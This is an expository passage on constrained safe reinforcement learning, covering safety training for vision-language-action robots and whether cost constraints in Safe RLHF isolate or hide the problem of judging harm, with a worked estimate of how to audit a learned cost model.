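Robots make part of the measurement easier, because a contact sensor or a simulator can record a collision, but experience is harder to gather. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) points out that trials with physical robots are expensive and that unsafe exploration has physical consequences, unlike a bad draft of a text. *SafeDojo* (2026) therefore trains the policy on video generated by a model, which predicts what the camera would show after each action and estimates the risk of collision from its internal representation of the scene. This avoids real accidents, but the training doesn't count collisions that the video model fails to predict.

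A robot can cause harm without a collision, for example by leaving a cup where it will later fall, and training data rarely label safety at every step. Tayal and Nambi's *ShieldVLA* (2026) replaces manual cost labels with scores from a model that interprets images and rates each scene against a written rubric. They also argue that limiting expected cost often leaves some violations or makes robots too cautious, so their method separates pursuing reward in safe regions from recovering near unsafe states. Across five benchmarks, it reduced the cumulative safety cost by an average of 57% relative to SafeVLA and raised the task success rate by 0.13. The rubric is easier to inspect than thousands of labels, but each scene's score now depends on how another model applies it.

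*VLSA* (2025) criticises training methods like SafeVLA's for treating safety as a penalty instead of a firm rule. It adds a separate layer that enforces explicit constraints while the robot operates, but somebody must still specify which actions to block.

### Does the formalism hide the problem or isolate it?

The inequality D_k(π) ≤ V_k looks the same whether D_k counts lost packets or averages a neural network's predictions of crowdworkers' opinions. Critics of the formalism can argue that this similarity hides the difficulty of defining a cost that people must judge. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) assumes that each kind of preference comes from an underlying numerical score and sets limits on the scores it learns. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026)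 assumes that every step has a true harmlessness value between 0 and 1 and requires the discounted total to meet a given minimum. These assumptions make proofs possible by restoring the fixed cost function of the network problems. In the resulting theorems, "safe" means that a policy meets limits on these numbers, which a reader could easily mistake for a claim about harm itself.

The argument for the constrained formalism is that it isolates the problem of judging harm. When Dai and colleagues asked for a single overall preference, agreement between workers fell to 61.65%, and the researchers' approval rate dropped from at least 90% to below 80%. With separate questions, they could measure how often people disagreed about harm and how often the cost model misclassified it. They could also refit the cost model after a successful attack without changing what counted as helpful. With a single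 mixed reward, a high score for a harmful answer could result from an error about harm or from a strong preference for helpfulness.

The evidence favours this second view, with two qualifications. First, the separation comes from the labels and the cost model, so a weighted sum of reward and cost would also provide it. The constraint adds only an explicit limit. Second, the cost model in Safe RLHF is a network with about seven billion parameters, which developers can test on examples but can't read as they could read the definition of a lost cell.

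The isolation is therefore useful only if developers keep testing the cost model on new answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends fresh human judgements, hostile prompts and calibration checks in addition to the learned score. In the last row of the constructed example, the cost model passes 9,850 answers, of which 300 are harmful. If people labelled a random 1,000 of the passed answers, they would find about 30 harmful ones. That is enough to estimate the true rate at 4.5%, to within about one percentage point, but the labellers would still miss a wrong dosage that only a pharmacist would notice.
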